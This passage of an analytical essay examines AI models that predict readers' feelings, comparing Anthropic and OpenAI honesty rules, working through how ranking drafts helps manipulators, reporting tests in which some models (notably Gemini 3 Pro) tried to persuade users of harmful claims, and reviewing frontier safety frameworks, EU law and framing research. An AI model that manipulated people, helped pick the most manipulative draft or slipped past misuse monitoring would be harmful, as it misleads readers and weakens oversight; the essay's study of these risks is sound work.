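The insurer's message is harder to judge. Worry about one's children is relevant to buying life insurance, since people buy it to protect them. But the message makes an early death feel likely, though very few healthy young fathers die in any given year, so the worry is probably too strong. The hurry is irrelevant, because a deadline doesn't affect whether the family needs cover. An honest insurer could still mention the father's children, but drop the threat that he will have to explain himself to them, and give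 the actual risk. Even then, there is no record that shows exactly how much worry a risk of one in a thousand deserves.

The procedure can also miss problems in text that is already plain. A restatement of the survival version of the hospital's leaflet could repeat it almost word for word, so the gap would be close to zero and the leaflet would pass. Restating it as ten deaths would produce a gap, but there is no reason to call the deaths the plain version and the survivors the slanted one. Neither restatement would show that the leaflet leaves out any figure for how patients do without the operation. To catch this, a model would have to detect that the figure was missing and then compare the leaflet with a version that includes it.

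### Predicting feelings without exploiting them

Most people who want models to predict readers' feelings would forbid them to exploit those predictions. A doctor who knows that her patient is terrified of needles may offer him a numbing cream, but she should not use his terror to sell him an expensive alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules roughly like this. The table compares Anthropic's January 2026 text with the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025).

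| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading with true words | Claude must not create false impressions, including by "selective emphasis" or "misleading implicature" | By default, the model must not withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding |
| Emotional appeals | Allowed when "accurate and relevant" | No general test, but the model must not lie to make a user feel better |
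| Manipulation | Influence through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency" | One way of steering users towards "an agenda of its own", which the model must never do |
| Exceptions | Companies that build on Claude can give it a persona, but cannot order deception that could harm users | Users and developers can override the rule against misleading people by explicit instruction |

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, that deal mainly with teenagers, false premises and models' statements about their own limits. The notes list no change to the rules in the table, but both updates also included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

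Anthropic comes closer to the honesty argument, because it mentions implicature and defines deception as trying to create a false belief that someone has not agreed to and would not agree to if she understood what was happening. Saul's dying woman might have agreed to a comforting falsehood, but Claude still could not tell her one, because Anthropic also rules out white lies, even about whether one likes a gift.

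OpenAI bans white lies as well. In its example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should not answer "I'm sure she'll forgive you", but it can acknowledge his guilt and fear and offer to talk about rebuilding trust. To follow the rule, the model has to recognise what he feels and avoid the reply that would relieve him fastest.

The companies disagree more about who can suspend these rules. OpenAI imagines a developer who builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that secret. If a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI accepts the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," though it warns developers that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies. Anthropic lets Claude play a persona and decline to confirm which model it runs on, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude. OpenAI's *Inside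 our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can change, so that a conversation's mood doesn't cause a model to drift from it. The change is therefore visible to whoever gives the instruction, but not to Fred's users.

OpenAI is strictest about politics. Its model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young people's money worries to stir up anti-government feeling. It should refuse to tailor political persuasion even to a user who describes herself and asks it to change her mind, because anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be its target. It may still give her general arguments for the other candidate. On most other subjects, it can argue a side when someone asks.

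Both sets of rules are weaker for text that a model writes on someone else's behalf. Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a persuasive essay for a user doesn't count as lying. Its rules on avoiding harm cover whether Claude should help one person manipulate another. If a fundraiser asked for the most guilt-inducing letter possible, those rules would therefore apply, rather than the part of the constitution that limits emotional appeals.

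### Whether anyone can apply these rules

Some of the rules are easy to check. OpenAI says the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so an auditor can ask whether a treatment works, ask again as a hopeful patient, and compare the claims in the replies. An agenda is harder to detect from one conversation, because an answer that favours an operation may be good advice. But if a model recommends the operation across thousands of conversations, including to patients who would do as well without it, the pattern is evidence of steering.

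Rules about misleading readers are more difficult, as an example from Anthropic shows. A woman whose pet died of an illness she could have prevented asks whether she could have done anything differently. Claude should not simply tell her that nothing could have helped. It can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to her at the time, and that her grief reflects how much she cared. Anthropic describes this as choosing what to emphasise while avoiding deception.

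But she may take the reply to mean that nothing would have saved her pet, which is false. If she does, the reply has misled her through emphasis, whatever its author intended. If she hears it as a gentle yes, it was honest and kind. Claude has to predict her conclusion before it replies, and so does an auditor reading the transcript, which doesn't show what she concluded. A model that couldn't predict readers' reactions could follow this rule only by luck, which is probably the best practical argument for teaching models to predict them.

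Applying the test for emotional appeals takes a different kind of judgement. An auditor can look up how often a heater catches fire, but he has to decide how frightened its owners should be. He also has to decide whether an appeal works by pointing to a real danger or by exploiting a weakness, and the same sentence can do both. Two careful auditors could disagree about the insurer's message without either misreading the rule.

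Anthropic accepts some of this uncertainty deliberately. It argues that specific rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and test, but that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI puts more weight on explicit rules with worked examples, partly because people can then debate the rules and tell faults from intended behaviour. It also argues that greater intelligence will not settle which trade-offs a model should make, because those depend on values. In the case of the pet's owner, a rule to answer every direct question bluntly would be easy to audit but would hurt her. If the rule were instead to be compassionate without deceiving her, each auditor would have to judge whether an answer followed it.

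*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test set has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, or fewer than three per clause. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short marking guide, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests and GPT-5 Thinking, the best performer, passed 89%.

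Those totals cover everything from tone to dangerous requests, so they don't measure how often a model manipulates people. Most of the conversations are also simple, and none includes an attempt to trick the model. With one marking guide, the grader only has to check whether a bot that must always answer with a single haiku did so, which anyone can see. Guo and Wolfe found that graders were more accurate with such guides than with the Model Spec alone, even though in theory the Model Spec should be enough. In a case like the pet owner's, whoever writes the guide would have to guess in advance what the owner will conclude, and the grader would rely on that guess.

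Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how they get models to follow their published rules and how far they succeed. For rules about misleading people, such a report would need evidence from readers. Developers could show people a model's replies, ask them what they now believe, and compare their answers with the facts. This would test the model's honesty and show whether the graders had correctly predicted what readers would believe.

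## The case for withholding the skill because it also serves persuasion

People who want developers to withhold the skill of predicting readers' reactions worry about dual use, the property of a skill or tool that serves both protective and harmful ends. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that predicts readers' responses can score drafts of a message by how strongly each one will move them.
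2. Anyone who can score drafts can pick the most moving one.
3. A person who wants to manipulate readers needs nothing more than that.
4. Therefore, a developer who trains the predictor also supplies a persuader.

A predictor can clearly score drafts, since a score is just a forecast about one draft. Picking the highest score takes no skill, and any chatbot can write the drafts. Researchers have already used a reward model to choose persuasive replies this way. The claim that a manipulator needs nothing more is weaker, because he also needs a way to reach people and a reason for them to trust him. Picking the best draft also has to gain him enough to matter.

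### What picking the best draft gains

Suppose the insurer that writes to young fathers asks a chatbot for 12 drafts of its message. If it could test every draft on a huge number of fathers, it would find that the average draft sells a policy to 8% of them. Some drafts would do better than others, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a draft one standard deviation above the average would sell to 12%. The insurer doesn't know which drafts those are. It asks a model to predict how well each will sell and sends the one with the highest forecast. On average, this gains it about

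r × s × m

where r is the correlation between the forecasts and the drafts' true effects, s is the spread of the true effects (here 4 points), and m depends on the number of drafts. If someone draws n numbers at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, m is the expected size of the largest. For 12 drafts it is 1.63.

The formula uses the correlation to estimate how much of a draft's forecast advantage is real. With a correlation of 0.3, drafts forecast to be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean have true effects that are, on average, only 0.3 × 1.63, or about 0.49, standard deviations above it. With perfect forecasts, it would be the full 1.63. A standard deviation is 4 percentage points, so the insurer gains about 2 points, selling to 10% of fathers instead of 8%.

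A correlation of 0.3 is weak. Such forecasts account for only 9% of the variation between drafts, and the chosen draft will do worse than the average one about three times in ten. But an insurer that writes to a million fathers can expect 20,000 extra sales. The table gives the gain in percentage points for other numbers of drafts and other correlations, with the spread still at 4 points.

| Drafts | m | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
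|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Doubling the correlation doubles the gain, while going from 12 drafts to 1,000 doesn't quite double it. A better predictor therefore helps a manipulator more than extra drafts do. The figures for 1,000 drafts are probably too high, because a search that large tends to find drafts whose high scores come only from the predictor's errors.

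The benefit of choosing among drafts depends as much on s, the spread in their effects on readers, as on the correlation between predicted and actual effects. If all the drafts make the same claims and wording hardly affects readers, s is close to zero and even perfect predictions give almost no advantage. A fraudster has a wider range of drafts to choose from than an honest writer because he can also vary the lies.

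### Reversing the score

If the insurer instead sends the draft with the lowest forecast, then by the same arithmetic the share of fathers expected to buy is 2 points below the average, or 6%. An insurer that wanted to avoid pressuring its customers could use the tool this way. An email program could do the same for incoming messages by writing 12 restatements of each, all making the same claims, and displaying the one that puts the least pressure on the reader.

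The argument about reversal resembles a known case from chemistry. Urbina and colleagues (2022) worked with software that designs molecules for new medicines and uses a model of toxicity to avoid poisons. When they made one small change, reversing the toxicity score, the software generated poisons, including known chemical weapons.

The comparison supports the claim that a score designed to protect people can also be used to attack them. Text is in some ways more worrying, because a letter is ready to send as soon as a model has written it, while a molecule still has to be made, which takes materials and a laboratory. But a poison can kill almost anyone it reaches, whereas the insurer's best draft changes the decisions of two fathers in a hundred.

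The analogy with drug design fails more seriously because the harmful direction isn't fixed in writing. A drug designer almost always wants less toxicity, but a writer may have good reason to want more feeling or less. A manufacturer whose heater can catch fire, for example, has to frighten the owners. A company that wanted to hide the danger would pick the calmest draft, and so would a tool built to protect readers from pressure. Reversing the score therefore doesn't determine whether the tool does good or harm. That depends on the facts about the heater, which the score doesn't measure.

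### Whether defenders gain as much

The arithmetic is the same for both sides, but their tasks often differ. A manipulator choosing among his own drafts needs to be right only on average. Someone who receives a message usually wants to know whether that particular message is manipulative, and a weak predictor is unreliable for that.

Suppose an email provider uses a predictor whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with how much messages move readers, and flags the highest-scoring tenth. Only about one in five flagged messages will be among the most moving tenth. That is twice the rate from flagging at random, but customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Even with an accurate forecast, the provider would have to decide whether the feeling suits the facts. At a correlation of 0.3, a manipulator can get more out of the predictor than a defender can, so developers have good reason to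 be careful about releasing a weak one.

A manipulator could also use the defender's tool to evade it. He could email drafts to his own account, see which ones trigger a warning, and send the most moving draft that doesn't. Email providers still use spam filters despite facing this problem.

The provider can limit the damage by keeping the predictor to itself. Its customers would see a warning or a plainer version of the message, but never a score they could use to rank drafts. This would keep the skill from the public but not from defenders. However, a hospital couldn't check its own leaflet unless the provider gave vetted organisations access to the tool.

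### What withholding would change

Opponents of withholding reply that general models have already learned a good deal about readers from the text they trained on. If that is right, withholding the training prevents only the improvement it would have brought. Suppose a general model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with drafts' true effects, and training the skill would raise this to 0.3. A manipulator choosing among 12 drafts could then gain an extra 0.1 × 4 × 1.63, or about 0.65 points. Someone choosing the gentlest draft would benefit just as little, so this reply weakens the case for training as well as the case against it.

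A manipulator can often do without forecasts by testing his drafts on real people, as advertisers have long done. The insurer could post each of its 12 drafts to 50 fathers and count the sales. With so few fathers per draft, luck would affect the counts, but they would still correlate at about 0.7 with the drafts' true effects. Sending the best-selling draft to everyone else would gain about 4.7 points, more than twice the gain from the weak predictor, for the price of 600 letters.

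A predictor is most useful to a manipulator who cannot run such a trial. A fraudster who wants to deceive one particular widow cannot practise on her. Someone spreading a false rumour on the eve of an election has no time for a trial, and a terrorist recruiter who tests his messages on strangers risks being reported to the police. The argument for withholding is therefore stronger for forecasts about a named person than for forecasts about readers in general. Hospitals mostly need general forecasts, but a chatbot talking to a frightened patient needs personal ones, so withholding those to prevent manipulation would also deprive the chatbot of them.

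### Whether refusals are enough

Developers could instead leave the skill in place and train models to refuse harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), by Kowal, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, reports that leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime. But many of them agree when asked to persuade other people to commit it.

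A test released in August 2025 instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement, shows it the user's opening message, and records whether the model tries. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. In the first round of testing, even the most cautious model tried to persuade users in roughly a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published results for three newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users of clearly harmful statements on topics such as mass murder, torture and child sexual abuse. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried almost every time, up from 35% of the time for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests involving conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI, though earlier models had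 refused almost none.

The instructions told the models that the conversation was part of a research study and that they should persuade as if their lives depended on it. Without those lines, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade in 75% of the clearly harmful cases. Changing how much it reasoned before answering made a larger difference. It tried in about 90% of cases on the low setting and about 25% on the high one, while the other two models stayed near zero on both. The rate also rose and fell across successive versions of Gemini Pro, with no overall trend.

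Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are a poor guide to what any company's current chatbot will do. They do show that developers can train a leading model to refuse such requests and that a company's next model can be worse at refusing them, but a manipulator who can choose among chatbots needs only one that complies.

The test records whether a model tries to persuade, and Kowal and colleagues could not ethically test whether people would be persuaded on such topics. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also tests how far its models change people's beliefs. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it manipulated people more effectively. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5.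 The margins of error were so wide that the experiment could have missed a real increase, and they think an increase is the most likely explanation.

Refusals are a weaker defence against someone who asks only for forecasts. A fraudster can write 12 letters himself and ask a model how an anxious pensioner would feel after reading each one. A hospital might ask the same question about 12 leaflets. The model can refuse if a letter is plainly fraudulent, but if only the fraudster could recognise the lie, the model has no good reason to treat him differently from the hospital. The FAR.AI test covers requests to persuade, so a model could pass it and still make these forecasts for him.

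A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for patterns across many conversations. An account that asks for forecasts of how readers will react to hundreds of nearly identical letters to pensioners is worth investigating, even if each request seems harmless. The company can't monitor use this way once people can download the model and run it privately. They can also retrain it to stop refusing, so releasing a strong predictor for download is much harder to justify than offering it through a monitored service.

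### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Some companies have published rules for deciding when a model's abilities have become dangerous. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its rules in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, the April 2026 revision. As of late July 2026, the company still listed that version as the latest.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

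Google DeepMind tests its models as they develop and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. The company can still sell a model that reaches the critical level, but it must first write a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal body must accept the safety case before the model goes on sale.

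The April revision also raised the recommended protection against theft of such a model. Google DeepMind now recommends measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminal groups, such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. It decided against more expensive measures because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. The revision also introduced lower tiers for significant but not severe risks. These tiers cover weapons and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation.

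The definition fits a chatbot that talks people into things better than it fits a model that scores drafts. It refers to changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also describes the level as covering direct interactions between people and AI, and links it to Google DeepMind's manipulation study, in which people talked with the AI. A pensioner who receives a fraudster's best letter has never interacted with the model that chose it, so a tool that only ranks letters would not clearly count towards the threshold. The company could still consider such misuse elsewhere in its safety work.

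The rules also allow for a version of the objection that the skill already exists. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for any one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

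### How OpenAI moved persuasion off its main list

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own, and graded each risk from "low" to "critical". By April 2025 the company's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

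OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

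The company concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, without going through them one by one. Persuasion is fairly easy to measure, since researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation. The size and speed of the harm are bigger obstacles to meeting the criteria. Suppose a fraud takes $1,000 from each victim, and using a model to pick the best letter adds two victims per hundred recipients. To do an extra $200 billion in damage, the fraudsters would have to write to ten billion people, which is more than are alive. Swinging an election or inciting a massacre could do far more harm per person persuaded, but it is much harder to show how much of that harm a model caused.

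In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will deal with persuasion in other ways, including the Model Spec's limits on political persuasion by its models, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that much of the problem needs society-wide solutions, such as the state laws it supports on labelling where AI content comes from.

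The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected the argument and reported that OpenAI's own model o3 had recommended restoring the category. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025), more neutrally, that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The change has a practical drawback, because rules about a model's behaviour and searches for misuse can reduce harm but don't give outsiders a regular measurement of how persuasive each new model is.

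Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in May 2026, in a different document. OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four large-scale risks, with election interference and influence operations as examples. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The fraudsters in the earlier example would need to reach 50 million people to cause an extra $1 billion in losses, which is at least possible.

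The listing has little detail so far. OpenAI defines tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a good way to catch the fraudster who asks for hundreds of forecasts, because his requests look suspicious only when someone sees them together. But the company would catch him only after he had started, and it couldn't use monitoring to learn in advance that its next model will be much more useful to him.

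OpenAI is also revising the Preparedness Framework. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, followed a security breach involving one of its unreleased models and signs that another might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. In it, the company promised stronger monitoring, security and alignment work but did not mention persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the revision a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its newest models, still assessed tracked capabilities under three headings: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

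### What European law covers

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI helps explain why manipulation reappeared. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and OpenAI wrote its new framework partly to satisfy the code. As a result, OpenAI includes manipulation in the list of dangers it keeps for regulators, though it leaves persuasion out of the list it chose for itself.

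While the code deals with what a model could do, Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, deals with what people do with an AI system. It prohibits selling or using a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The prohibition applies only if people also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

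Article 5 does not prohibit training a model to predict readers' feelings. A hospital can use those predictions to make a leaflet less frightening without violating it, but a company that sells a chatbot designed to frighten pensioners out of their savings clearly risks violating it. A fraudster who has a model rank his letters is a harder case, because he sends the top-ranked letter himself. Ordinary fraud laws already apply to him, regardless of how he chose the wording.

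To enforce Article 5, a regulator has to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. For the insurer's message, that means estimating how many fathers would have bought a policy after reading an honest version. The regulator could run an experiment, or it could first use a model to forecast how readers would respond to each version, then test the cases where the forecasts differ most. If developers withheld the skill from everyone, regulators would have to find those cases without the forecasts, while a large advertiser could still measure its readers' reactions by post.

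## Does wording move readers when the claims stay the same?

If readers respond only to a text's claims, a model that tracks claims captures nearly everything that matters about the text. Predicting readers' reactions would then add little, even for a manipulator choosing the most moving of 12 drafts. If wording does move readers, it may do so by leading them to different conclusions, which a model could predict without predicting feelings. Wording may also frighten or soothe readers whatever they conclude, and a model that ignores feelings would miss that part of the effect.

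### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

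Among students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, called prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further unit counts for less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. Suppose that saving x lives has a felt value of √x, and that x deaths have a felt value of −√x. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the outcomes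 are described as deaths, the gamble looks better, because 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the shrinking effect of each further unit is enough to produce the reversal.

Later experiments confirm the effect but suggest that the original figures were somewhat high. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes a project that retested 13 findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The effect in the disease problem appeared again but was distinctly smaller than in 1981. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, a database of replications, lists one from 2021 in which the effect appeared for both real and invented diseases.

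The psychologist David Mandel objected that readers might take both numbers as minimums, which would make the certain programme better in the version about lives than in the version about deaths. The hospital's leaflet has the same ambiguity. When Mandel used the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme in the version about lives and 26% in the version about deaths. When he added "exactly" to the numbers, the figures were 59% and 43%. This halved the gap, but he had only about 38 people in each group, and a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

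Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson of the blog Data Colada repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with "exactly". A colleague of theirs runs the experiment in class every year, also with "exactly", and had recently got 63% and 25% from 250 students. Mandel noticed a real ambiguity, but it seems to explain little of the result.

The disease problem makes it unusually easy for wording to affect the choice, because both programmes save 200 people on average and a student who cares only about that average has no reason to prefer either. A patient considering an operation usually has other things to weigh, such as her pain and her doctor's advice. A gap of 40 or 50 points in the classroom is therefore a poor guide to how much a hospital's wording would affect patients' decisions.

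### Three kinds of framing

*Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by Sher and McKenzie, divides these experiments into three standard kinds. The disease problem is risky-choice framing, which describes the outcomes of a certain option and a gamble as either gains or losses. Attribute framing describes a single quality of something in positive or negative terms. In a 1988 study by Levin and Gaeth, people rated ground beef more highly when it was described as "75% lean" than when it was described as "25% fat". Goal framing urges people to do something, such as wear a seatbelt, by describing either the advantages of doing it or the disadvantages of not doing it.

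Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, found that the evidence differs a good deal between them.

| Kind | Example | Evidence for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | 200 saved or 400 dead | Robust across hundreds of studies, with moderate differences in size between designs |
| Attribute | 75% lean or 25% fat | Seems reliable, but Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis of its overall size |
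| Goal | The benefits of a seatbelt or the dangers of going without | Very small and mostly not statistically significant |

The goal-framing result suggests that frightening words are not generally powerful. A warning about the dangers of going without a seatbelt seems to change behaviour little more than praise for seatbelts does, although it ought to be more frightening. Attribute framing also has limits. Kühberger cites recent work in which the effect shrank or disappeared once people could try the product. Someone who has tasted the beef relies less on its label, but a patient has to rely on the description of an operation because she cannot try it first.

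Moral judgments also shift with wording. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. When different people read the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50, a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' average answers. At that size, a random reader of one version gives a higher answer than a random reader of the other about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. The true average is probably lower, because they also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

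Much research on "framing" changes the claims as well as the wording, so it does not bear on this question. For example, a newspaper can present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a strain on the budget. Those are different considerations, so a reader who responds to them differently is responding to content. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing studies published between 1997 and 2007, of which about 60% used frames of this sort and only about 20% used equivalent descriptions. Someone who cites "the framing literature" as proof that wording alone moves people is therefore probably citing many studies that didn't test this.

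### What a choice of words gives away

The main objection to the usual reading of these experiments is that people do respond to wording but are not mistaken to do so. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent without being "information equivalent". They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which description the speaker picked.

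Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that people can draw different conclusions from equivalent statements because they also learn what the speaker said. A participant in an experiment learns that a treatment has an 80% survival rate only because somebody tells her so. "The speaker said that 80% survive" is not equivalent to "the speaker said that 20% die", so she can draw different conclusions from each. This answers the objection that wording cannot matter because whatever follows from one statement also follows from an equivalent one.

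How much she should conclude depends on how speakers behave. Suppose that half of all treatments do better than the usual one. Doctors mention the survival rate for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others, and otherwise mention the death rate. A patient who hears a survival rate can work out the probability that the treatment is one of the better ones:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

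If she hears a death rate, the same calculation gives 0.25. The figures are invented, but the inference holds whenever speakers are more likely to use a description in one situation than in another. A patient who prefers the treatment described by its survival rate is then using evidence that the literal claims don't contain.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers behave this way. They had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted every die to favour one colour. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

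Listeners pick up on the habit. In another experiment, people poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. Questionnaires showed that the participants had not guessed what the experiment was about.

A description can also reveal what the speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor. Some had read about a brilliant team and others about a hopeless one, but both teams had the same rate of successful projects. People were much more likely to give the success rate for the brilliant team and the failure rate for the hopeless one. An earlier experiment had found that managers give more money to a team when they read its success rate instead of its failure rate. This makes sense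 because a success rate usually comes from someone who admires the team.

This argument justifies the direction of the attribute-framing effect better than its size. In the calculation above, the survival wording should raise a patient's confidence to 67%. If it raised her confidence to 95%, she would be overreacting to a real clue. Measuring such overreaction would require knowing how often doctors use each description, which few experimenters have tried to find out.

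### What this does to a literal reading

Because of information leakage, a reader or a model that ignores everything but the literal claims can miss evidence. For example, a doctor's choice of words can hint that a treatment does better than usual without claiming it, and a patient who ignored the hint would know less about the treatment.

A model's wording can mislead readers even when its claims are true. Suppose a chatbot always quotes survival rates rather than death rates because its training rewarded reassuring answers. A patient used to human doctors may take this choice as a hint that the treatment is better than usual. The chatbot would have quoted the survival rate for a worse treatment too, so the hint is false. To avoid misleading her, it could add how the figure compares with those for other treatments, which is a literal claim that anyone can check.

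Listeners can reasonably draw inferences from a candid speaker's choice of words, but a persuader can exploit that habit. Sher and McKenzie asked some people to talk a listener into the certain programme in the disease problem and others to promote the gamble. Those promoting the certain programme were more likely to describe it in terms of lives saved, anticipating how a listener would react.

The evidence so far suggests that a model could handle much of attribute framing by predicting what people infer. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports this with two experiments on 1,593 people. It studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which literally claims that the two are equal but makes boys the standard for judging girls.

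In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report that girls and boys perform equally well. One version said that girls do as well as boys, and the other said that boys do as well as girls. Participants then had to choose which sex was naturally more skilled and copy out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among those who did not copy out a comparison, 77% chose boys after reading the first version and 35% after reading the second. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%. Participants could not answer "neither", but they could report low confidence in their choice.

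Holmes and colleagues also tested how well people spot such implications. They described a journalist who privately believes that members of one invented group run better than members of another, and asked which of two equivalent sentences he would write. People who had gone along with the implication about maths got 80% of these questions right, compared with 70% for those who had not. Skill at these questions predicted the framing effect better than any other trait they measured, including reflective thinking. It did so again in the second experiment, which used groups with no stereotype attached, such as people from Montana and Wyoming.

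Framing does not work only on careless readers. In this case, the people who understood language best were more susceptible, because they noticed what the sentence implied. People who named the comparisons as an influence showed a weaker effect when a stereotype was involved, but not otherwise. Some of them probably saw the implication and rejected it. A model that predicts readers' inferences therefore also has to predict which ones a particular reader will reject.

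### Effects that inference does not explain

Nobody has shown that information leakage explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether much relevant information leaks in problems of that kind. In a preliminary experiment, they showed people both programmes in full, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore learn something about the speaker's preference from the description. But most people mentioned both the lives the gamble might save and the deaths it might cause, while the descriptions in the original experiment never mentioned both.

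Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems is harder to defend as reasonable. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

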